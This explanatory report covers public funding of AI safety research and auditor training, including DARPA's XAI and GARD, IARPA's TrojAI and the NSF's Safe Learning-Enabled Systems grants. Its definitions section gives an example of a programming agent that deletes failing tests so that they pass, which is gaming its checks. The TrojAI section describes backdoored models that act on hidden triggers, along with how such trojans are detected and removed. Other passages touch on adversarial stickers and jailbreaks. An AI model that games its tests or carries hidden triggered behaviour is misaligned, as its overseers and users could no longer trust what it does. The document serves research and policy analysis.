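# Public funding for AI safety research and the training of AI auditors

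## Why governments pay for AI safety research and auditors

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems go wrong and how to keep them doing what people want. Much of it happens inside the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rest happens at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. The US military's research agencies began funding parts of the field in the 2010s, and civilian funders in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region followed. Legislators have started to require independent audits of AI developers, but very few people know how to carry one out. Governments therefore have to decide which research to fund and whether to pay to train auditors.

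### What the money is for

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings or from systematic tests of what it does. Suppose a hospital's model accurately detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. A researcher traces which parts of the image drive the output and finds that the model relies on a mark left by the portable scanner, which nurses wheel to the sickest patients. The model will therefore probably fail at another hospital, even though it works at this one.

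Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A few well-placed stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier label it a speed-limit sign. A robust classifier would still label it a stop sign.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A programming agent told to make failing software tests pass may delete the tests, which satisfies the instruction but defeats its purpose. AI control means using technical limits, monitoring and intervention to keep a system within authorised bounds even if alignment has failed. For the programming agent, that could mean an isolated machine, a second program that checks each command, and an engineer who must approve any change before it reaches customers. These measures can work even if nobody finds out why the agent deleted the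 tests.

Audits differ from evaluations, though people often confuse the two. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a laboratory might give its model 100 hacking exercises and count how many it solves. An audit independently examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. An auditor visiting that laboratory would check whether it ran the hacking test that its safety policy promised, whether the model it tested was the one it later released, and who decided what to do about the score. The auditor might rerun the exercises, or might not test the model at all. A company that tests its own model, however carefully, has done an evaluation but not an audit, because it isn't independent. Assurance is the wider term for all the evidence and services, audits included, that justify trust in an AI system.

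### The case for public money

The economic argument for public funding is much older than AI safety. Richard Nelson observed in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that the results of basic research are often useful to firms other than the one that paid for it. A firm that considers only its own profit will therefore do less research than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Kenneth Arrow added in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that firms cannot fully insure against the risks of research, and that knowledge is hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge its value until she has seen it, and by then she has it for free. Arrow concluded that the shortfall is worst for the most basic research, and that government, or some other body that does not depend on profit, has to pay for some of it.

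Here is how that works for safety research, with made-up numbers. A method for catching models that conceal their own errors costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $6 million to each of four developers. Together they would gain $24 million, yet none of them has a reason to spend 10 to get 6. More generally, let c be the cost of the work, b its value to the developer that stands to gain most, and B its value to everybody, the public included. A subsidy has something to add only where

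b < c < B.

If b is larger than c, some developer will pay for the work without help. If c is larger than B, nobody should.

With only four firms in the market, developers might fund safety research jointly, and to a small extent they have. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several philanthropic partners, announced an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million. But B also includes benefits to people outside the industry. When a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the patients bear much of the loss, and they may never have been customers of the company that built the model. Even a developer with no competitors would therefore underspend on preventing such attacks. Economists' usual remedy for harm to outsiders is liability or regulation, which raises b by giving the developer a financial reason to prevent the harm. Grants are a second-best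 remedy for that part of the problem.

Some safety questions also have no early commercial payoff, so b is close to zero for years. *AI Forge* (2026), from the US military's research agency DARPA, justifies a new programme on the grounds that many AI problems important to national security remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial uses. The claim is plausible, although an agency launching a programme has an incentive to make it. Few chatbot buyers will pay extra for proof that the product would stay within set limits on a battlefield network.

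The argument for funding auditor training is slightly different. Gary Becker pointed out in *Human Capital* (1964) that employers have little reason to pay for skills that workers can take to a rival. In his account, trainees pay instead, typically by accepting lower wages during training, so a subsidy may not be needed. This seems less likely to work for AI auditing, because the size of the profession depends on new laws that legislators may still amend. Developers could pay for the training, but auditors would then owe their training to the companies they are supposed to examine.

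### The case against

Developers already have reasons to do safety research, because a model that ignores instructions or is easy to trick is a bad product. For much of the field, the developer's own benefit from the research exceeds its cost, so the market-failure argument for public funding does not apply.

Private companies developed reinforcement learning from human feedback and published it, and rivals took it up, although Nelson's reasoning would lead one to expect too little of this sort of work. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, set out the method, partly as a way of giving AI systems goals that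 are hard to write down. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

The same example supports a further complaint, that some safety work also makes models more capable. Human feedback helped turn an erratic text predictor into something companies could sell. A government that funded this kind of research would be subsidising product development, and if it worries about the pace of AI, it would be paying to speed it up. Plenty of safety research has no such effect. A better test for concealed errors, for example, does little by itself to make a model more powerful. But a funder cannot always tell from a proposal which kind of research it is, and an interpretability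 result that explains why a model fails may also help a developer fix it.

Another objection is that frontier developers hold the models and the computing power, so a university team with a generous grant but no access to either will end up studying smaller or older systems. In DARPA's announcement, programme manager Matthew Marge says that companies build the large models and own the compute while universities do the deep foundational research, so work that needs both is hard to pursue in either place alone. The objection applies to funding without access, and a funder can partly answer it by negotiating access for its researchers.

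Public money may also replace private money. If a developer plans to spend $5 million on a problem but drops the plan once a ministry offers universities $5 million to work on it, total spending stays the same. Economists call this crowding out, and they also use the term when a grant draws scarce researchers away from equally valuable work. A funder should care about additionality, which is the research that happens only because of the grant. Economists have measured both crowding out and additionality in other sciences, with mixed results.

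These objections seriously weaken the case for a general subsidy to alignment research, but they weaken the case for funding work whose results a developer might prefer not to see much less. No company gains much from giving outsiders a better way to show that its model is unsafe, or from a larger supply of people qualified to check. If any work in this field is well suited to public funding, it is probably this kind.

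### How governments pay

Governments most often fund this work through grants, which pay researchers to carry out projects they have proposed and leave them considerable freedom in how they do it. The funder sets the scope in a published call for proposals, known as a solicitation. A contract pays for a defined piece of work with milestones, and the government can stop paying if the contractor misses them. A prize pays only for a result, so the competitors bear the risk of failure. Prizes work best where judges can easily check success, which they can't do for much of alignment research.

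A government can also hire the researchers itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this, and their staff can work with classified material and negotiate directly with developers for access to models.

Scholarships pay for a person's training and leave the research topic mostly open, though some require recipients to work for the government afterwards. An example from outside AI safety is a fellowship within the Genesis Mission, a US programme for using AI in scientific research. According to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, the department plans to spend $20 million on launching the fellowship in 2027 for 100 doctoral candidates, who will train in AI alongside their own science and intern at both a national laboratory and a company.

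Finally, computing credits pay for researchers' time on powerful machines or their use of a company's models. Credits partly solve the equipment problem, but they are hard to value. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that industry partners have committed $2.5 billion to the Genesis Mission in compute, model access, tokens (the units in which companies bill for model use) and other help, but such a figure depends on the price the supplier sets for its own product.

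### How much money there is

Philanthropy is the easiest part to count. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2026, lists the main donors, with amounts that its compiler describes as often best guesses from public information. Adding up the rows gives roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. The largest entries look like this:

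| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | 2025: publicly listed grants from two of its funds; leaves out unlisted ones |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Money it directed, much of it other donors'; 2026 doubles the first half-year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Guess from $130M of grants so far and a $1B plan for all causes |
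| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 2026: plan stated in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 2026: midpoint of an announced $20–40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2025: 27 grants in a programme for foundational safety research |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The sums include some double counting, because funders give to one another. Besides research, they cover policy work, training courses, biosecurity and the welfare of AI systems. The Schmidt Sciences row comes closest to what a government research council would recognise as a safety grant programme, but it is tiny by comparison. The OpenAI Foundation's grants could just as well be counted as company money, because the foundation owns a large stake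 in a frontier developer.

Philanthropy already serves as Arrow's "other body" outside profit and loss in AI safety, and it is growing fast. A government that adds $20 million to a field with $1.8 billion of philanthropic money adds little to the volume of research, but it can fund work that one dominant donor would not choose.

Estimates of how much companies spend on AI safety research are close to guesswork. Developers do not report this spending separately in their accounts, and it would be hard to separate if they tried. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is both safety work and part of finishing the product. Two people using the same payroll could produce totals that differ several times over.

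Governments publish budgets for individual programmes, which are spread across agencies and labelled differently. Two early commitments show the rough scale of spending. UK ministers announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that later became AISI, and Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute. Both sums pay for more than research. For example, the UK taskforce's first brief included helping the country adopt AI.

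The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, shows how much a government can spend on AI when AI is a priority. The usual figure for its first year is $434 million, which UA.News credits to Science News. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists $159 million for 12 larger "Phase II" awards and a first-year total of 297 projects. If the $434 million is right, the other 285 projects share about $275 million, or just under $1 million each. That fits UA.News' description of most of them as small nine-month grants. The Phase II money covers three years, so the $434 million is the total awarded and overstates what researchers spent in the first year.

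The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) had announced more than $320 million for the Genesis Mission's AI capabilities, and it is unclear whether the $434 million includes any of that. The much larger figure in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) includes commitments from more than 15 agencies, which are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as awards. The 18 scientific challenges in that announcement concern subjects such as childhood cancer, the electricity grid and nuclear forensics, and none is about how AI models work internally or whether they are reliable.

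In the first year of its Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy promised about as much for AI as a scientific tool as the largest philanthropic funder gave to AI safety in 2025. The department also moved quickly, opening its main call for proposals in March (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026) and selecting 278 projects by July. The process of awarding grants therefore does not seem to be what keeps public AI safety programmes small.

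Both chambers of Congress turned down the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, FedScoop reported in November 2026, and a Senate committee's draft would cap Genesis-related work at about $467.8 million. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the mission's head, Darío Gil, has also had to deny reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it. A safety programme inside a fixed science budget would face the same suspicion. Public funding for one area can also displace public funding for another, and an announcement of new awards does not show which research lost funding to make room for them.

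## DARPA and IARPA programmes on explainable and robust AI

The early US programmes on interpretability and adversarial robustness came from DARPA and its counterpart in the intelligence agencies, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Officials at the two agencies worried about analysts who could not tell why a system had flagged a photograph, vehicles that misread an altered road sign, and models from outside suppliers with sabotage hidden inside them. Each worry led to a programme, though neither agency set out to fund "AI safety" as such. All three programmes have ended, so their results can now be assessed.

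### How a defence research programme works

A DARPA programme usually starts with one programme manager's idea. The agency hires these managers from universities, companies and the military, typically for three to five years, and each has to persuade the agency's leaders that a hard problem has become solvable. Managers still prepare their case using a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the 1970s. The list covers what is new in the approach, who would care if it worked, what it would cost, and how it would be tested for success midway and at the end.

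The manager then presents the idea to possible bidders. For explainable AI, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) described the test problems, schedule and deliverables to them nine months before work began. A formal solicitation follows and divides the work into technical areas. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, for example, offered several awards for research and one for building the means to test it. DARPA could make these awards as contracts, grants or other kinds of agreement. Whatever the legal form, the winning teams work in phases towards milestones. A separate team, often from a government laboratory, runs or at least designs the tests.

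Funding stops when a programme ends, and its software and datasets decay unless someone else maintains them. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows funding for a contest on sharing radio spectrum falling from $25.2 million in one year to $2 million in the next because the contest was finishing. In the same budget, DARPA's applied-research line for AI was $69.2 million in fiscal 2018, and the agency requested $161.2 million for fiscal 2020 as it started new programmes.

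This way of working produces specific questions and real tests, which ordinary grants often lack. But it fixes the questions years in advance, which is risky in AI. DARPA wrote its call for explainable AI before anyone had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and IARPA planned its programme on sabotaged models more than three years before ChatGPT.

### Explainable AI

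David Gunning, the manager of DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI), started from an apparent trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding. The most accurate machine-learning methods, such as deep neural networks, were the hardest to understand, while decision trees, whose branching rules a person can read, were usually less accurate. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe three ways to improve both. Researchers could modify neural networks to learn features that people recognise. They could improve methods that are already readable, such as models of cause and effect. Or they could vary a model's inputs, without examining its internal workings, and infer a simpler model that roughly reproduces its answers.

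Work on DARPA's Explainable AI programme began in May 2017 on a four-year schedule. Eleven teams built systems for intelligence analysts deciding which of an algorithm's findings to report and for operators deciding which tasks to hand to an autonomous vehicle. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

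DARPA judged explanations by their effect on the people who received them. The experiments compared people doing a task with a system that explained every decision, the same system with partial or no explanations, and a standard system that could not explain itself. Researchers measured people's satisfaction, their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. They also tested each person's mental model of the system, for instance by asking what it would do next. The laboratory acting as evaluator was less independent than its title suggests. In the first phase it supplied a template, and the teams picked their own test problems and ran their own experiments.

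Matt Turek, who took over from Gunning, reports in his slides *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases, and they could make performance worse if they took too much effort to read. The slides give no effect sizes for these findings. About 10,800 of the participants worked unsupervised, many of them through online services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so most of the evidence probably comes from people who were neither analysts nor operators.

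Results from two of the teams show that people can like an explanation without learning much from it. In one study, 22 people worked with a system that detects pedestrians and explains its output as a short narrative of causes. They trusted the system more and accepted it more readily, but they got no better at predicting what it would do. The study was small and might have missed a slight improvement. Still, the aim was appropriate trust, and the explanation may have done harm if it led people to rely more on a system they understood no better. Another team had people work through a structured review of an AI's decisions, modelled on the army's after-action review. They found more of the flaws in the AI's reasoning, with fewer false alarms, than people who had the explanations without the review. The procedure for using an explanation seems to matter as much as the explanation itself. Druce,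 Niehaus and colleagues (2021) likewise concluded from their part of XAI that explanations need to be closely tailored to the situation.

Some of the clearest gains were for people who build and test models. Turek reports that a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, which checks whether a classifier relies on the same evidence as in training, raised accuracy on similar-looking aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%, and on birds from 82.3% to 85.0%. At Carnegie Mellon University, a person using an XAI tool was better at spotting sabotaged image classifiers than the automated detectors available in September 2020. The programme also produced the Explainable AI Toolkit, an open-source software collection that the contractor Kitware helped assemble.

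XAI had a different audience from most of today's interpretability research, which is written for developers and other researchers, but some of the methods are similar. One team, led by the company Charles River Analytics, probed a network's internal representations to find out how it encoded concepts that a user had named. It then systematically added or removed those concepts and recorded how the output changed. Researchers now do much the same with language models when they locate a concept in a model's internal activity and amplify or suppress it. The main novelty is that nobody has to name the concepts first. Sparse autoencoders, a currently popular method, learn a long list of candidate features from the model's activity, and researchers then have to work out what each feature means. XAI's user studies remain relevant to this work because researchers can also feel that they understand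 a model and still fail to predict what it will do.

### GARD

DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019, when attacks were outpacing defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers and broke six completely and one partly. Many of the defences had worked only because they were tested against weak attacks. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes DARPA as saying that researchers were growing pessimistic because effective defences might prove much harder to design than new attacks.

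As DARPA (2019) put the problem, existing defences protected against particular attacks that their designers had chosen in advance. The agency wanted defences that held against broad classes of attack, and a theory to explain why they held. In the simplest case, a classifier f is robust at an input x if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change the defender promises to withstand. The words "for every" are what make this difficult. A test can try only some of the possible changes, so passing it proves little unless the tester has searched hard for the worst one. The choice of ε matters too. A proof that covers tiny changes to all the pixels says nothing about a printed patch that replaces a few of them completely.

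DARPA paid several teams to work on this. Intel led one with the Georgia Institute of Technology and described it as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research also took part, according to ExecutiveGov.

The programme's most durable product was probably its testing tools. DARPA (2021) released Armory, a testbed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks in set scenarios, then vary the scenarios to see whether the result holds up. Armory draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that the programme paid to extend. MITRE contributed a public set of photographs of adversarial patches in real scenes, taken under varied lighting and camera angles. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD in its later years, said he wanted researchers to learn how their ideas really worked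 and to avoid common mistakes in testing them, a goal worth funding given what Athalye and his co-authors had found.

DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA had requested $10 million for GARD's last year, fiscal 2024, and nothing for 2025, and that some of the programme's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Turek told the outlet that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against physical attacks and digital noise, but DARPA does not seem to have published scores that would let outsiders check this claim.

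### TrojAI

IARPA ran its programme on trojans much more openly. A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that stays dormant until an input contains a particular trigger. For example, a sabotaged network monitor might catch every intruder except the one whose traffic carries the trigger. Ordinary testing will miss this because the testers don't know what to look for.

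IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 to develop software that could estimate the probability that a finished model contained a trojan, with little or no access to the model's training data. Anyone who downloads or buys a model has similarly limited access, and outside auditors often do too. Work began in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 added the task of removing detected trojans. Four teams of companies and universities competed. IARPA does not usually publish what its programmes cost, because the US intelligence budget is largely classified.

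The testing is the most useful part for other funders to copy. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST, the federal standards institute, and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. For each round, NIST published some models for the teams to learn from and kept others secret. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them on its own machines with no network connection. No team could inspect the test models by hand or tune its software during the test. Because teams could resubmit about twice a day, they might slowly fit their detectors to the hidden models through trial and error, so NIST kept a further set in reserve to catch this. A public leaderboard showed the results, and outsiders could enter.

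NIST first scored trojan detectors using cross-entropy. For a clean model, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the detector assigned to a trojan. A probability of 0.9 loses 2.3 points, while 0.9999 loses 9.2, although both wrongly flag the model as trojaned. Teams therefore spent a lot of effort making their probabilities less extreme. IARPA later switched to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

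The teams converged on two methods. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models, particularly with clean examples for comparison, but gets worse as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would push the model into a suspicious answer. It needs far more computing, and Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful method in the later rounds. Detectors for images rarely worked on text without extensive rebuilding, and many depended heavily on how NIST had trained the models in a given round.

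The programme added language models late, after Meta released the parameters of its LLaMA models in 2023. In the first round on them, in April 2024, detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0 on only 12 hidden models. If half of those models were clean, a random ranking would separate them perfectly from the trojaned ones about once in 924 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain any single score. But 12 models can't represent many of the ways to plant a trojan. When the testers substituted 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the scores of some of the perfect detectors dropped, in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing. The same kind of check on an earlier round, with smaller models that answer questions about a text, had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

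Removing a trojan proved harder than finding one. NIST scored attempts with a measure it called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of the model's ability kept).

If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and leaves the model 90% as accurate as before, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. On the leaderboard for language models in late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and its repairs left triggers working about 66% of the time. The entry that suppressed triggers most reduced their success rate to about 40%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice exam, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and describe large language models as "a security crisis".

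Some clean models had learned shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors flagged these "natural trojans" as sabotage. The hospital model that relied on the portable scanner's mark had learned a shortcut of this kind. Such a result is a false alarm for a security agency looking for sabotage, but it is useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a model is reliable. A trojan detector can therefore also help find ordinary flaws.

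TrojAI also produced some of the better evidence on how well interpretability methods can deal with hidden faults, because NIST knew which faults it had planted. One team of testers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise when a trojan was active in the models from the April 2024 round. The median best score was 0.993, and most of the signal had appeared by the fourth of the models' 32 layers. Probes averaged 0.998 when training had placed the planted response directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text. Training such a probe requires examples of the trojan at work, which a defender facing an unknown trojan doesn't have. Sparse autoencoders can learn their features without such examples, but Reese and colleagues found that the autoencoders struggled to isolate trojan features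 without some supervision.

Another test addressed XAI's question of what people make of an explanation. The testers' software, which reconstructs a trigger from an image classifier and redraws it as a recognisable picture, came second in a 2024 competition. A hundred people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. They identified a clownfish 92% of the time and a fork 85%. Triggers that changed the texture of the whole image were much harder to recognise. Of the four texture triggers, people identified jellybeans most often, at 27%, and elephant skin and wood grain only 5% of the time each, which is worse than guessing.

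The models, test software and results are public, and Reese and colleagues say that other researchers now use the datasets as a standard. They also say that they involved the wider research community less than they had hoped. It is hard to know how much of the field's progress is due to IARPA. Academics had already published the basic attack and one of the best-known trigger-inversion defences before work began in 2020, and frontier developers have since studied backdoors in their own models. But few other funders would have paid to train thousands of deliberately sabotaged models and keep some of them secret for years, so the test collection is the part of TrojAI least likely to have existed without IARPA. One of the final recommendations is that organisations set up a dedicated attack team or a certification body to test models before critical use. Either would need people with the skills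 of TrojAI's testers.

### The programmes of 2024 to 2026

DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), returns to theory. DARPA announced it in *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) to find out whether mathematics can guarantee when a generative model will show a capability and when it won't. DARPA states in the solicitation that methods for guaranteeing this do not currently exist. GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* lists three levels of ambition: specific problems, classes of problems, and natural classes of problems. In arithmetic, these might be a single sum, all sums of ten-digit numbers, and perhaps the sums that people really ask about. One set of teams develops the theory, and another tests it at scale on real models.

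DARPA also uses the call's scope to steer research. The version in EPFL's *U.S. DOD DARPA* (2024) excludes work that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements" to existing practice. A better benchmark would presumably not qualify, even if it would help people who have to test models now.

AIQ is under way. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records a May 2025 award to SRI International, which had led one of the TrojAI teams. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract to build the evaluation framework and run tests. Both companies worked on the earlier programmes. Using repeat contractors keeps scarce expertise together, but it also suggests that DARPA's money reaches a fairly small group of organisations that know how to work with the agency. The theory teams have a hard task, because a guarantee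 about a language model needs a precise description of the inputs it covers, and users can type anything.

CLARA (Compositional Learning-and-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) instead aims to provide assurance by combining machine learning with automated reasoning, the branch of AI that derives conclusions from explicit rules, so that a person can check a system's conclusions as a chain of logical steps. This revives XAI's idea of methods that are readable from the start. However, a valid chain of logic can start from a false premise, for example if the learned part of the system has misread a photograph. DARPA published the call in early 2026, so it is too early for results.

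SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which DARPA opened to bidders in 2025, is the most practical of the new programmes. It aims to create a standing team to attack the military's own AI-enabled vehicles and drones under realistic conditions, using physical deception, cyberattacks, electronic warfare and attacks on the models themselves. GARD's researchers mostly tested defences in software, where an attacker can adjust an image pixel by pixel. SABER should show how many of those attacks still work on a moving vehicle in the field. The results will be most useful to the armed forces, and DARPA may well keep them secret because they would also help an enemy attack American drones. In 2026 DARPA returned to open research on interpretability, control and robustness with AI Forge, which it runs with civilian agencies.

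## The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main US funder of non-medical basic research at universities. It runs no research teams of its own and, unlike DARPA, seldom sets researchers a task and tests the results. In February 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant competition for AI safety research, with $20 million for two rounds. Part of the money came from philanthropy.

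### How the call came about

NSF negotiated with its two partners for about a year before the call appeared. They were Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz do much of their giving. Open Philanthropy lists a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. The donors presumably wanted NSF's reach and standing, since its calls go to every computer science department in the country and an NSF grant helps a young professor get tenure.

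The program's $10 million a year was a large sum for the field. Toby Ord had estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the world spent $10–50 million a year on reducing the risks of advanced AI. But it was only a little over 1% of NSF's AI spending, which exceeded $800 million in fiscal 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF funded 500 new AI programs in 2023 with more to come*.

The call came out three months after ChatGPT, so the partners must have done most of the planning before anyone knew how popular chatbots would become. The title also suggests this, because "learning-enabled system", which means any system with machine-learning components, was a phrase most common among engineers who work on drones and cars.

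### Peer review of a new topic

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the agency would choose which proposals to fund. A programme officer picks outside experts, usually three to ten, who review each proposal in writing, as a panel, or both. The officer then makes a recommendation to a division director, who decides. The donors, including Open Philanthropy, could observe the review process and read reviews with the reviewers' names removed, but they had no vote, and their employees could not take part in any proposal. Researchers who thought Open Philanthropy's concerns about AI were exaggerated could therefore apply without having to please it.

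Review panels work best when the reviewers agree on what good research looks like. A new topic has few experts, and some of them will be applying for the money, so the programme officer has to fill the panel with researchers from neighbouring fields, who bring their own standards. In 2023 a control theorist could show a panel theorems and a flying robot, while an alignment researcher was more likely to offer an informal argument about systems that nobody had built yet.

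NSF gave reviewers four extra criteria: the system's components, a plain-language rationale, a safety plan and a validation plan. These helped panels compare unlike proposals, but they also suited applicants who already knew how to write down a guarantee. Rajeev Alur organised a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania for the grant holders and others. Its report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), notes that most of the grant holders came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (machines under software control) or formal methods (mathematical proof about software). Outsiders can't tell whether this was due to the reviewers, the wording of the call or who applied, because NSF does not publish rejected proposals.

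### What counted as safety

NSF wanted guarantees that were "end-to-end", meaning that they covered a whole system and not just one part. A car's pedestrian detector may be nearly perfect, but the car also has to brake in time. Each applicant had to state the safety property, the conditions under which it would hold, and a way to check how far it did hold. One common form of such a guarantee is

if the environment stays within E, then P(the system leaves S) ≤ δ,

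where S is the set of safe states and δ is the largest acceptable chance of leaving it. For a delivery drone, E might be wind below 40 km/h, S every position at least two metres from a building, and δ one flight in a million. The guarantee promises nothing in a 50 km/h wind. NSF acknowledged that proving safety for every possible input might be impossible, and it accepted evidence from systematic tests in realistic but pessimistic conditions.

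The call also covered monitoring, because a running system will meet hazards its designers didn't anticipate. It included interpretability methods for reverse-engineering a trained model to find behaviour that external testing would miss, and then changing the model's internal logic directly. NSF's list of unwanted behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a fair description of misalignment. An alignment or interpretability researcher could therefore have applied, provided the proposal ended in a precise claim about safety.

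The grants excluded research on defending systems against attackers, probably because NSF already had a large cybersecurity programme. This ruled out research on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, only months before they became one of the best-known problems in the field. One of the four discussion groups at the grant holders' February 2025 workshop was about attacks and defences.

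### The by-product clause

NSF also excluded proposals that would raise safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety". Suppose a self-driving system causes ten collisions per million kilometres. Either a better image classifier or a monitor that slows the car whenever the existing classifier is unsure might cut that to six. Only the monitor clearly fits the call for proposals, because it makes the car safer without making the classifier more accurate.

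The clause stops researchers from presenting any improvement in AI as safety research just because better systems make fewer mistakes. Safety research can still qualify if it also makes a system more capable. The monitor, for example, would qualify even if it made robotaxis good enough to sell.

*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes a funded project in which Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania planned to work with a four-legged search-and-rescue robot. Most of the robot's data comes from walking on flat ground and provides little information about danger. A slip on a patch of oil is far more informative. Matni and Pappas wanted a theory for identifying such "safety-rich" data and a robot that would recognize situations outside its training. The robot would then have to weigh its own safety against learning something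 for the next version. Matni said he was "okay with losing a few robots." More data from flat ground might improve the robot's average performance, but the project focused on rare failures.

A University of Illinois project on language models is harder to judge. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, reports that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang received $800,000 to measure and reduce false, inconsistent and harmful answers. They proposed to compute their safety measures automatically with optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about a dose with 5 mg 70% of the time and 10 mg the rest, but split 50–50 when the user rephrases the question. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 20% of the answers by 5 mg, so the distance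 between them is 0.2 × 5 = 1 mg. A perfectly consistent model would score zero even if its dose were always wrong, so the team also planned to check answers against documents from the internet.

This project meets the wording of the clause, since Zhao and Zhang target measures that they define as safety. But a chatbot that states fewer falsehoods is also more accurate, and developers already have good reason to build one. The problem is the phrase "unrelated to safety". Accuracy about drug doses is related to safety even if accuracy on a standard quiz may not be, so an applicant can often meet the clause by choosing a use where accuracy affects safety.

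Abstracts can also be too vague to test. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* reproduces the abstract of a joint project on robots and other autonomous systems. The abstract repeats parts of NSF's call nearly word for word, including the complaint that fixed test sets give "only limited assurance". It lists control theory and formal methods as the project's tools but gives no safety property. The full proposal must have been more specific, but anyone who measures a programme's influence by searching abstracts for safety language should expect to find some of the funder's own prose.

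### What NSF funded

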